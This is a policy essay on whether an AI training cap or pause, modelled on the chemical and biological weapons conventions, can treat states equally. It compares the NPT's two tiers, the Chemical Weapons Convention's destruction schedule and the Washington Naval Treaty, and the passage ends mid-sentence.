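# Universal AI prohibitions modelled on the chemical and biological weapons conventions: can they treat all states equally?

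## Two kinds of weapons treaty and the charge against AI limits

Since the 1960s, governments have written two kinds of treaty against weapons of mass destruction. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban the weapons for every member on the same terms and require any member that holds them to destroy them.

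The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers and campaigners now propose treaties to limit how powerful AI systems may become. Critics suspect that such a treaty would work like the NPT, letting the United States and China keep what they have already built while everyone else loses the right to build it. One answer is to copy the other kind of treaty, which sets a single rule for all states and requires the leading states to give up whatever it forbids. How good that answer is depends partly on what people find unfair in the nuclear treaty.

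### The nuclear treaty's two classes

Under Article IX of the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five states qualify: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. They are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes them as the only countries the treaty permits to possess nuclear weapons. Every other state counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it does later. India, which first tested a device in 1974, has never joined the treaty and could do so only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would now mean giving up its arsenal.

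The two classes make different promises. Under Article I the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a state outside their class to make them. Under Article II the others promise not to make, receive or seek help with nuclear weapons at all. So the first group limits what it does for others, and the second limits what it does for itself. Inspection is lopsided too. Article III obliges the second group to open all the nuclear material in its peaceful facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it places no such duty on the five. Even the procedure for changing the treaty favours them, since an amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state. (It also needs the votes of all other parties that sit on the IAEA's governing board at the time, but most of those seats rotate.)

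In return, the states without weapons got Article IV, which recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those who can to share equipment and knowledge. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the deal in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) as keeping "the nuclear states with nukes", trying to stop the rest from getting them, and letting the rest have nuclear power as compensation. Article VI commits every party to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. But nine states, four of them outside the treaty, still held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to Arms Control Association's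 *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

When the UN voted on the NPT in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it and 21 states abstained, according to the IAEA. The abstainers included India, Brazil, Argentina and even France, which the treaty placed in the favoured class. The treaty now has 191 parties, by the count in a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that people generally credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. Someone can believe that and still call the treaty unfair. It is an awkward precedent because it is a two-tier treaty, giving different rights to two classes of states, and yet it may well have made everybody safer.

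### One rule for every state

The Trench's *A Middle East Zone Free from Non-conventional Weapons (2)*, a post on a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, contrasts the NPT with the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which it calls "entirely non-discriminatory". No party to these conventions may have the weapons, all parties have the same obligations, and each has one vote. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of poison gas and germs in war but left states free to stockpile them. The biological convention of 1972 was the first multilateral treaty to prohibit a whole class of weapons. The chemical convention added an inspectorate. It also obliges each party to destroy the chemical weapons and production plants it owns, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2026 NTI, a non-profit that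 tracks weapons treaties, counted 193 ratifications of the chemical convention. Three states had not signed it, and one had signed but not ratified. Each of these two conventions is a universal prohibition, meaning a ban that is worded the same for every party and lets no class of states keep the forbidden thing. A state that already has the thing when the ban begins is a possessor state.

### What a limit on AI would limit

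Engineers train a modern AI model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through a program while a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its answers. After training, the weights are a file, and anybody with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Some companies keep their weights secret, but others publish them, and those models are called open-weight. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

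Training takes specialised chips, many from the American company Nvidia, in data centres that may hold tens of thousands of them. Scher says one H100, a common Nvidia chip, uses about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. Because chips come in many types, analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

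Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second (roughly an H100's peak speed) reach 10^24 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A hundred such chips would take about 116 days.

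A compute cap forbids anyone to train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. The limit does not depend on who does the training or how fast, so it is the same for a poor state with few chips as for a rich one. A cap is also practical to check because chips are expensive physical objects that inspectors can count. In an estimate he calls speculative, Scher says about three factories make the core component of nearly all of them. A cap becomes less effective as better methods produce more capable models with the same compute, so his proposed treaty would also restrict AI research. Under a universal pause, which goes further than a cap, all states stop training more capable general models until they have met stated conditions.

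The drafters of such treaties most fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built such a system.

### The ladder

China is the only country besides the United States with real frontier capability, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Advanced chips and computing infrastructure are mainly in these two countries, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) adds that many other countries depend on technology they neither develop nor fully control. Most AI chips are in American data centres, although *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that the number in smaller countries is growing fast.

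Ladder-pulling is the charge that those who advanced without limits now impose limits that stop others from following. The serious version accepts that the danger is real. It doesn't rely on the cruder claim that the leaders invented the danger, which is easy to dismiss if the danger turns out to be real. Suppose every state signs, in good faith, a rule against training anything larger than today's biggest models. The American and Chinese companies that trained those models before the rule existed would keep the weights, chips, customers and experienced engineers. A country that has trained nothing comparable could at best match today's models, and it may lack the means to do that. In the meantime it would have to rent models on terms that the owner can change. A full pause would leave it worse off, because even catching up might be forbidden. The treaty would therefore give legal force to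 the gap that existed when it was signed.

In June 2026, without any treaty, the US Commerce Department briefly moved to bar foreign nationals from two frontier AI systems, then restored access at the end of the month. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, treats the episode as a repeat of the nuclear bargain, in which, judging by Pakistan's experience, the United States "leased" its expertise rather than truly sharing it. The essay is a polemic, and one brief cut-off doesn't establish a policy, but the episode does show that states renting AI systems risk losing access in a way they wouldn't if they owned them.

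Both supporters and opponents of AI limits compare them with the NPT. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Klein and Patrick that examined the treaty's conditional access to peaceful technology as a model for AI. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, also cites the way the treaty pairs restrictions with a promise to share technology. Critics who distrust that promise can point to the nuclear record.

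The people who make the charge don't all mean the same thing by it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, wants India to support a temporary, verifiable pause, but only together with wider access to computing and models, since a pause alone "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". India's government has similarly argued that governance must not freeze the gap in capability, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. In The Indian Express' *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities*, a former Indian ambassador to China cites the nuclear order as evidence that leading powers' efforts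 to reduce risk between themselves can lead to discriminatory controls on others.

In all of these, China ranks at the top with the United States, but Chinese state media place it lower. The ambassador reports that Global Times, a state-run newspaper, read Amodei's essay as a plan to widen the American lead by restricting China and then to negotiate a mutual slowdown from strength. So under an AI limit China would be both a possessor state and an accuser. Even the American government has used the argument. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling the Paris AI summit that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Vance was arguing against regulation in general, and by "incumbents" he presumably meant companies.

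For now, the charge is a warning about a treaty that nobody has negotiated, and it seems weaker as a description of the present. Ladder-pulling requires someone at the top who wants to pull, and in the autumn of 2026 that fits a few company heads better than either government. By the ambassador's own reading, neither Washington nor Beijing wants to slow frontier AI development. That September, twenty countries, including Kenya and South Africa, and the European Union called for human control over frontier AI, but neither leading power signed. The signatories asked for testing, outside review and incident reports, which fall well short of a cap, but their call shows that some states far behind the leaders want rules too.

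The charge would have force even if every state voted for the treaty, because states also differ in how much they can shape one. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) list unequal influence in multilateral bodies as one of four imbalances in AI governance. The other three are concentrated infrastructure, concentrated capital and models, and the pressure to adapt to other countries' regulations.

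### The reply, step by step

No single author seems to have written out the whole reply from the chemical and biological conventions. Pieces of it exist, and put together they make this argument:

1. The NPT is unfair because it gives two classes of states different rights.
2. A ban that is the same for all states, and that makes holders give up the forbidden thing, lacks that fault.
3. The chemical and biological conventions are bans of this kind, and they have worked.
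4. A limit on AI can be written in the same way.

Therefore a limit on AI need not be discriminatory.

A 2020 post on The Trench about the Middle East, which does not discuss AI, comes closest to stating the first two premises. It reports the first as an "often-heard complaint" and asserts the second directly. It also notes that chemical weapons were still part of conflicts in the region at the time, which complicates the third premise, so "worked" has to mean something weaker than that nobody cheats.

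The fourth premise comes mostly from the drafters of AI treaties, though they haven't settled on one model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes principles from both the NPT and the chemical convention. Scher cites the chemical and biological bans as evidence that states can forbid a technology, and makes no claim about fairness. He also acknowledges that the analogy is weak in places. Private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. AI systems become both more useful and more dangerous as they become more powerful, so a ban cannot separate the harmful part from the beneficial part as neatly as the nuclear treaty tries to. And AI is not yet universally seen as dangerous, as germs and nerve gas are.

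One of Scher's contrasts supports the reply, however. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that its makers could not control would kill them along with everyone else. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence denies latecomers nothing they could have used. But the charge regains its force if the rule also covers useful systems, as any cap low enough to leave a margin of safety probably would.

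Even if all four premises are true, they show only that an AI limit can avoid the NPT's particular fault, two sets of written rights. MK's frozen hierarchy objection is about where states end up, whatever the text says. To answer it, the reply needs a further premise, usually unstated, that a rule equal in form is also equal in effect. A rule is equal in form if its text is the same for every state, and equal in effect if it requires comparable sacrifices and does not fix one state's advantage over another.

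A treaty can apply the same rule to every state and still favour some of them. Suppose the drafters of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had dropped its separate classes of state and written that, from 1 January 1967, no state may manufacture a nuclear weapon. That rule would have been equal in form, but the five nuclear-weapon states would have kept the arsenals they had, and India would have been about as badly placed as it was under the real treaty. Lawyers call it grandfathering when a rule lets existing holders keep what it forbids to newcomers. A compute cap that applies only to training after a certain date has the same structure.

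This is why the second premise has two halves, and the half about giving things up matters most to the argument. What states would have to give up depends on what the treaty forbids. If it forbids superintelligence, no state has one to surrender, and the leading states can comply fully while keeping every model and chip they own. If it forbids models above a size that the leading states have already passed, those states would have to delete them. *The Closing Window* says that nobody could verify the deletion of catastrophically dangerous models once they exist, and the same difficulty would apply to any weights that someone can copy.

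## What it means for a treaty to treat states equally

The Trench calls the chemical and biological weapons conventions non-discriminatory because their members have identical duties and equal votes. MK's complaint about a frozen hierarchy is instead about the position a rule leaves each state in. A treaty can have identical rules, comparable results or comparable influence without having the other two.

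### Equal in form

A treaty can be unequal in form even if it doesn't name the states it favours. The NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state names nobody, but its cut-off date still divides the parties into two classes. An AI treaty would have the same flaw if it let each state keep training models up to the size it had reached before signing.

The legal ideal behind equality in form appears in Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter, which bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". How much this requires is open to argument. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), takes it to include equal rights to security, self-defence and even the possession of weapons, so the NPT appears to violate it. But *Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, starts from the point that international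 legal regimes depend on consent. On that view, a state that joins the NPT is using its sovereignty even though it accepts a lesser position. The Charter can't settle the matter, because it also gives five states a permanent veto in the Security Council.

### Equal in effect

In his novel *Le Lys rouge* (1894), Anatole France mocked the idea that identical rules are enough for equal treatment. He wrote that the law "forbids the rich as well as the poor to sleep under bridges", to beg or to steal bread (translation from Harper's Magazine, *France on the Majesty of Law*, 2007). The ban on sleeping under bridges does not burden the rich, because they have beds.

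*Minority Schools in Albania*, decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice in 1935, concerned whether a rule that applies to everyone can still be unequal. In 1921, soon after joining the League of Nations, Albania promised its minorities the same treatment "in law and in fact" as other Albanians, including an equal right to run schools at their own expense. In 1933 it changed its constitution to close every private school in the country. Albania argued that this was equal treatment because the majority lost its private schools too, and that sparing the minority's schools would give the minority a privilege. Greece replied that applying the same rules to groups with different needs produces only apparent equality.

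The Court, a forerunner of the International Court of Justice, rejected Albania's argument. It reasoned that equality in law rules out discrimination of any kind, whereas equality in fact may require different treatment to reach "an equilibrium between different situations". Only the majority could get the education it wanted from state schools, so closing all private schools hurt only the minority. The Court also refused to read an "equal right" as a power to abolish the right for everybody. Its president, Sir Cecil Hurst, dissented because he thought the words plainly meant the same right that other Albanians had.

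The judges were interpreting a promise about people inside one country, whose text contained the words "in fact", and they didn't lay down a general duty for treaties between states. Still, Albania's law applied the same prohibition to everyone but did not harm the group that already had what it needed from another source. A ban on training large AI models could likewise be harmless to a state that already has some.

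Equality in effect can be judged by what each state sacrifices or by where each state ends up, and the two can conflict. Suppose one state has ten bombs and its neighbour has two. If each gives up one, they sacrifice the same number, but the ratio between them grows from 5:1 to 9:1. If each gives up half, the ratio stays at 5:1. If each gives up everything, they end up equal, but the stronger state has destroyed five times as many. So when states start from different positions, a treaty that leaves them equal has to demand unequal sacrifices. The chemical and biological weapons conventions demand more of states that possess the weapons, and few people think this is unfair to those states.

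### Equal say

States have an equal say if they have comparable power to set, check, enforce, change and end a rule. At a minimum, a state should be free to refuse a treaty, but even that freedom doesn't always protect it from rules made by others. Harald Muller (2013) describes how the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, led the way in writing standards for the export of nuclear technology, and how UN Security Council resolution 1540 then "transformed NSG rules into universal law". On his account, the same rules then applied to all states, including those outside the group that had no part in writing them.

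### A road, some wells and five navies

A treaty against AI more powerful than any yet built could resemble a speed limit on an ordinary road or one imposed halfway through a race. On a road where most cars can't go faster than 110 kilometres an hour, a limit of 120 restricts only the owners of fast cars. Hardly anyone would call this unfair, because those owners lose only the freedom to endanger other people. The treaty would likewise restrict only the United States and China, since no other state is close enough to building such AI. In a race, however, a limit that makes all the cars go at the same speed also preserves the leader's existing lead. Which comparison fits the treaty better depends on how much being ahead is worth while the limit lasts.

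Suppose that forty farms lie over an aquifer that is running dry, and that ten of them have wells when the village bans new ones. The same rule applies to every farm, but the ten lose only the chance of a second well, while the other thirty lose any chance of a first. Grandfathering the existing wells has a respectable defence. The ten dug lawfully, probably with borrowed money, and if the village tried to fill in their wells, they would fight the ban while the water ran out. However, the ban also increases their advantage, because nobody else can dig and the ten can now sell water at a higher price than before.

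The village could reduce this inequality and still keep the ban on digging. If the aquifer can safely supply 100 units of water a year, the village could meter the wells and give each farm 2.5 units, or it could let the ten keep their advantage for only five years. A ban that all forty farmers debated and voted on is also easier to accept than the same ban written by the ten.

Governments have sometimes written an unequal result into a treaty openly. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships (the largest warships of the time) and stop building them for ten years, as Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) reported. Thirty of the 66 were to be American. France and Italy joined the three in signing the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. The text in Foreign Relations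 of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) lists by name the ships that each power "may retain" and limits the tonnage that could later replace them:

| Power | Capital ships it could keep at first | Limit on replacement tonnage (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 60% |
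| France | 10 | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 33% |

These limits followed the fleets states already had. Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reported that the 5:5:3 ratio between the first three powers reflected their existing strength, including partly built ships. Other clauses were identical for all five, such as the maximum of 35,000 tons per capital ship. The halt in new building also bound all five, but with different exceptions: the United States could finish two ships and Britain could build two, while France and Italy could lay down new tonnage in 1927, 1929 and 1931. A halt without any ratio would also have left the fleets unequal, but the treaty would not have needed to specify unequal limits.

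Japan had reasons to accept the smaller figure. Its navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, said Japan had never claimed a fleet equal to Britain's or America's, according to The Spectator (1921). He also saw that the American fleet would shrink and become less of a threat, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. If the alternative was a building race against a much richer country, 60 percent may have been more than Japan could otherwise have kept. Judging a treaty's effect on a state therefore requires comparing the state's position afterwards with the one it would have reached without the treaty, as well as with its position before. When a gap is widening, a freeze can help the states that are behind.

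Japan also had some say. It kept the Mutsu, a new battleship that the American plan would have scrapped. But according to the official statement in Press Association's *Smaller Navies*, the United States then decided to finish two more ships and scrap two older ones to "preserve the relative strength". Japan could change the list of ships but not the ratio. The treaty was therefore unequal in form and locked in an unequal position, though the strongest power scrapped the most ships and every party negotiated and signed.

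### What makes the nuclear treaty unfair

The first premise of the reply to the ladder-pulling charge is that the NPT is unfair because it gives two classes of states different rights. Tannenwald describes four grievances among states without nuclear weapons, and they support that premise only in part:

- Nuclear deterrence protects the states that have the weapons and some of their allies, while the rest have to rely on law and morality.
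- The IAEA and the Security Council work to stop new states from getting the weapons, but no institution does the same for disarmament.
- Inspections are compulsory for states without nuclear weapons and only voluntary for the five.
- Arms controllers want more states to give up enriching uranium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, while at least eighteen mostly rich and powerful countries go on doing it. To the others this looks like the "haves" pulling up the drawbridge.

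If the treaty had only one class of states and a single ban on making new weapons, the complaint about inspections would go away. But nobody would supervise disarmament, and the dispute over enrichment would continue.

Tannenwald argues that international rules need not demand exactly the same of every state if there is "a principled basis" for the difference. In the NPT, that basis was a bargain in which most states gave up nuclear weapons for good and the five nuclear powers promised to work towards giving them up later. States without nuclear weapons believed they had joined a regime that would lead to a disarmed world, but now see it as a way of managing the existing order for the benefit of the nuclear powers. Thomas Doyle (2013) similarly writes that the nuclear-weapon states have chosen to keep their weapons and concentrate on stopping others from getting them.

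The timing of the complaints supports this diagnosis. The treaty's two classes have been the same since 1968, but Tannenwald finds that complaints about double standards grew after the Cold War, when states without nuclear weapons lost patience over disarmament. If the classes alone were the problem, the end of the Cold War should have made little difference. The complaints grew even though the United States and Russia made large cuts to their arsenals, which suggests that the other states care less about the number of warheads than about whether the inequality will ever end.

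Having less say makes it harder for the non-nuclear states to bring about disarmament. They regularly propose formal ways of monitoring it, but the nuclear powers reject these proposals. Any state can block a text at NPT conferences, which decide by consensus, but it can't use that power to make the nuclear powers disarm.

Some of the resentment is about states outside the treaty. Egypt gave up nuclear weapons, while Israel never joined and has them. Changing the treaty's duties would not help Egypt unless Israel also signed, so a universal prohibition needs universal membership as well as uniform wording.

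Dividing states into two classes still does some harm in itself. An official list of permitted owners strengthens the idea that nuclear weapons go with great-power status, and Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference that made the treaty permanent, wrote of "nuclear apartheid". But the larger complaint is that an inequality meant to be temporary has no end in sight, and identical wording for all states would not end it by itself.

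### The defence of unequal rules

Christopher Ford, a lawyer who has worked on non-proliferation for the US government, argues in Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* that critics of the NPT worry too much about fairness. In his view, nuclear weapons might destroy humanity, so who owns them matters far less than whether anyone uses them. Giving them to more states for the sake of fairness would add to the danger. He concludes that an unfair arrangement that prevents catastrophe is "a perfectly good solution". He also tells disarmament campaigners that if the weapons are useless, the states without them are missing little, and if they are useful, their owners will be hard to persuade to give them up.

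Ford is right that unfairness is a bad reason to spread a dangerous weapon, but his argument only shows that an unequal treaty is better than a disaster. It doesn't help us choose between two equally safe treaties, and in that case we can choose the fairer one. Unfairness may also make a treaty less safe. Tannenwald reports that states without nuclear weapons resist stronger inspections, even ones that would work, because they think the extra burden is unfair. She concedes that the treaty has lasted for decades despite these complaints, so the damage is gradual.

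Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former US defence official, set stricter terms in a column in the Taipei Times (2005). He thought countries judging impartially could accept unequal possession of nuclear weapons if the states that had them kept them only for self-defence, took special steps to avoid using them, helped to preserve the independence of all states, and cut their arsenals as politics allowed. A state that wants nuclear weapons can't claim that the risk is its own business, because its neighbours would bear the risk too.

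Nye thought that the NPT came close to meeting these conditions. The weak point is the phrase about what politics allows, because the states that own the weapons judge that themselves. Eighteen years later, in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023), he still considered abolition unlikely in the short term. He also wrote that if every state agreed to disarm, the successful cheaters would most likely be secretive authoritarian governments. This is an objection to equal bans, since a ban in the same words for all would then favour the states that are hardest to inspect, and AI weights are much easier to hide than missiles.

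### Questions for an AI limit

The same tests raise several questions about any cap or pause on AI training:

- Does the text give every state the same permissions, or does a date, a size threshold or a list of licensed developers sort states into classes?
- What would the United States, China and a country with no large AI developer each have to give up, and would the leaders lose anything they already have?
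- When the limit ends, will a country that was behind at the start be closer to the leaders than it would have been without a treaty?
- Who chooses the number of FLOP, who inspects the data centres, and whose agreement does it take to lift the limit?
- If the treaty leaves some states worse placed than others, does it also make those states safer, can they check this for themselves, and when does the inequality end?

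## How the Chemical Weapons Convention bound states that had the weapons

A ban with the same terms for every state is easy to write when no state has the weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention was harder to write because the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents between them, and the American government insisted for about twenty months on keeping a small stockpile. The final text gave no state that right, so the convention is a good test of whether a uniform ban can bind strong states as well as weak ones.

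### A ban defined by purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague that the *Chemical Weapons Convention* created, publishes the convention's official text. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It must also destroy any that it owns, the factories that made them, and any that it abandoned on another party's territory. When the convention took effect on 29 April 1997, the same duties applied to parties with no weapons and parties with thousands of tonnes. It has no cutoff date that divides its parties, as 1 January 1967 does in the NPT.

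Article II defines a chemical weapon by what its owner means to do with it. A list of banned substances would not have worked, because industry still needs some of the chemicals that armies have used as weapons. Chlorine and phosgene were both used in the First World War, but chlorine also treats water and phosgene is used to make plastics. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, therefore counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks could justify holding a few tonnes of chlorine, but no permitted purpose would justify a warehouse of nerve agent. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on poisoning people, and law enforcement.

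The definition also protects countries that had no chemical industry in 1997. Article VI gives every party the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, so these countries kept the right to build one.

Inspectors use three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to look. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and holds substances such as nerve agents that have little or no peaceful use. Schedules 2 and 3 hold chemicals with more civilian uses, and factories that handle them report data and admit inspectors. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that a chemical intended for weapons is a chemical weapon even if no schedule includes it. The schedules are easier to change than the convention's articles. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. A change to Schedule 1 took effect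 in June 2020.

### Declarations and inspections

Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, where and how many. It must also list every weapons factory it has had and every transfer of weapons it has made since 1946, and submit a plan for destroying any weapons and factories it still has. Inspectors check the declared weapons, and the state may then move them only to a destruction plant.

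One exception does favour former owners. A state may leave out weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. The wording is the same for every state, but it helps only those that once had weapons to bury or dump. This is a small form of grandfathering, and it covers waste rather than usable arms.

Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, and this burden falls mostly on industrial countries, the reverse of the pattern under the NPT. While the chemical talks were still going on, the Swedish diplomat Johan Molander pointed out in *The Chemical Weapons Negotiation at a Critical Juncture* (1990) that routine inspection as then drafted would reach only a few developing countries, because few had large enough plants.

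A party that suspects another of cheating has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which it may demand at any place in the other's territory. The accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at its point of entry. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of all its members (31 of 41), and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The OPCW describes the principle as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal.

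Challenge inspections were among the hardest provisions to negotiate. The United States had proposed making them compulsory in 1984, but by 1990 its delegates would not state a firm position. China wanted the Council to decide on each request whether to send inspectors. Molander objected that the Council would have no independent information and would have to decide politically, and that in such bodies some states are less popular than others and some "can throw more weight around". Requiring Council approval would have protected states with allies. In July 1991 the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan put forward a joint draft, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The final text kept a role for the Council, but an inspection goes ahead unless a very large majority objects.

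Governments also worried that inspectors would see secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Britain tested the problem with practice inspections at its own sites. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990), by a technical adviser to the British delegation, describes one at an air force station that stored nuclear weapons. The hosts let the inspectors pick any 20 percent of the bunkers, then covered the sensitive objects inside before opening the doors. The inspectors could not learn what all the bunkers held, but the hosts could not have moved chemical weapons out of the way because they could not predict which bunkers the inspectors would pick. At a nuclear weapons factory, the hosts divided the most sensitive building into about forty zones and made the same offer.

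No state used its right to request a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is unknown how well one would work against a strong state that wanted to obstruct it.

### The order of destruction

The timetable for giving up the weapons is in the Verification Annex, which has the same legal force as the articles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on the US government's website for the treaty. OPCW's *A. Declarations*, the part of the annex that deals with stockpiles, sorts weapons into three categories:

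- Category 1 is weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents and mustard gas.
- Category 2 is weapons based on any other chemical.
- Category 3 is unfilled shells and bombs, and equipment made for using them.

Owners had to start destroying Categories 2 and 3 within a year and finish within five, in equal yearly portions. Category 1 was larger and more dangerous to handle, so they had ten years for it, with a series of intermediate deadlines. Each deadline required a state to have destroyed a set percentage of its own stock. The table compares an owner with 40,000 tonnes, the stock the Soviet Union reported in 1990, and an imaginary state with 1,000 tonnes. It assumes that everything is in Category 1 and that both states destroy only the required minimum.

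| Deadline | Share destroyed | Larger owner has left (tonnes) | Smaller owner has left (tonnes) | Gap (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0% | 40,000 | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| April 2000 | 1% | 39,600 | 990 | 38,610 |
| April 2002 | 20% | 32,000 | 800 | 31,200 |
| April 2004 | 45% | 22,000 | 550 | 21,450 |
| April 2007 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annex bases this order on "the principle of levelling out", which it does not define. The idea is that unequal stockpiles should converge as destruction proceeds. The gap in tonnes shrinks, but the larger owner still has forty times as much as the smaller one until the last phase, and each may keep 55 percent of its stock into the final three years. The drafters wanted states to feel no less secure during the ten years than before, and the first years to build confidence and experience.

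Levelling out can also mean cutting to equal amounts rather than by equal percentages. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed bilaterally to cut their stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each by 2002, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Starting from 40,000 tonnes, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy 35,000, while a state starting from 10,000 would have had to destroy 5,000.

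The choice between the two methods no longer matters once every state has reached zero, but it matters a great deal if the owners stop partway. If destruction had stopped in 2004 with every deadline met, the state with 40,000 tonnes would still have had 22,000, and the convention would have looked like the NPT, with a few large owners promising to finish later.

Article IV also makes each state that has chemical weapons pay to destroy them and, unless the Council decides otherwise, pay for the inspectors who watch the destruction. Poorer countries had objected to helping pay for supervision of the American and Soviet stocks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, and they largely got their way.

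### The proposal to keep two percent

Four months before the American plan appeared, Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1989) that developing countries' greatest fear was another non-proliferation treaty with "two classes of states". Developed countries that already had stockpiles would be the "responsible" class, and everyone else would have to accept the discrimination.

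President George H. W. Bush presented the plan in September 1989 in his *Address to the 44th Session of the United Nations General Assembly*. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%* reported that the United States would destroy 98 percent of its chemical weapons in the treaty's first eight years if the Soviet Union joined. It would keep the other 2 percent until it was satisfied that every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. According to Molander, the first version also reserved a right to keep producing new weapons up to that level. These were binary weapons, in which two less dangerous chemicals mix to form the poison. Congress, the chemical industry and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev all opposed this production, and the administration gave up the right to it but kept the 2 percent reserve.

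In June 1990 the Soviet Union joined in a revised proposal. Under it, a conference of all the parties would decide in the treaty's eighth year whether to destroy the last stocks, but any state that had formally declared its chemical weapons before the end of 1991 could veto the decision. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had done so.

This would have been a two-tier treaty with a cut-off date, like the NPT, and the favoured states would have controlled whether their privilege ended. Molander reports "an indignant outcry" from non-aligned states and quieter despair among most American allies.

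The argument for the reserve was serious. A state that destroyed all its weapons while a hostile government stayed outside the treaty could no longer answer a gas attack with gas, and the United States believed that the threat of such a response would deter that government. Negotiators in Geneva also knew that a ban would not last without the important owners of chemical weapons. Molander accepted this but thought the reserve would make the problem worse. Other states would be less likely to join a treaty whose central duty two members could suspend, and if the strongest military power said it needed a few hundred tonnes of gas, weaker states would conclude that gas was worth having. He wrote that "there is no room for a veto" if the treaty was to attract many members, and proposed instead a review open to all parties from the sixth year, with decisions by consensus or, failing that, by a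 qualified majority.

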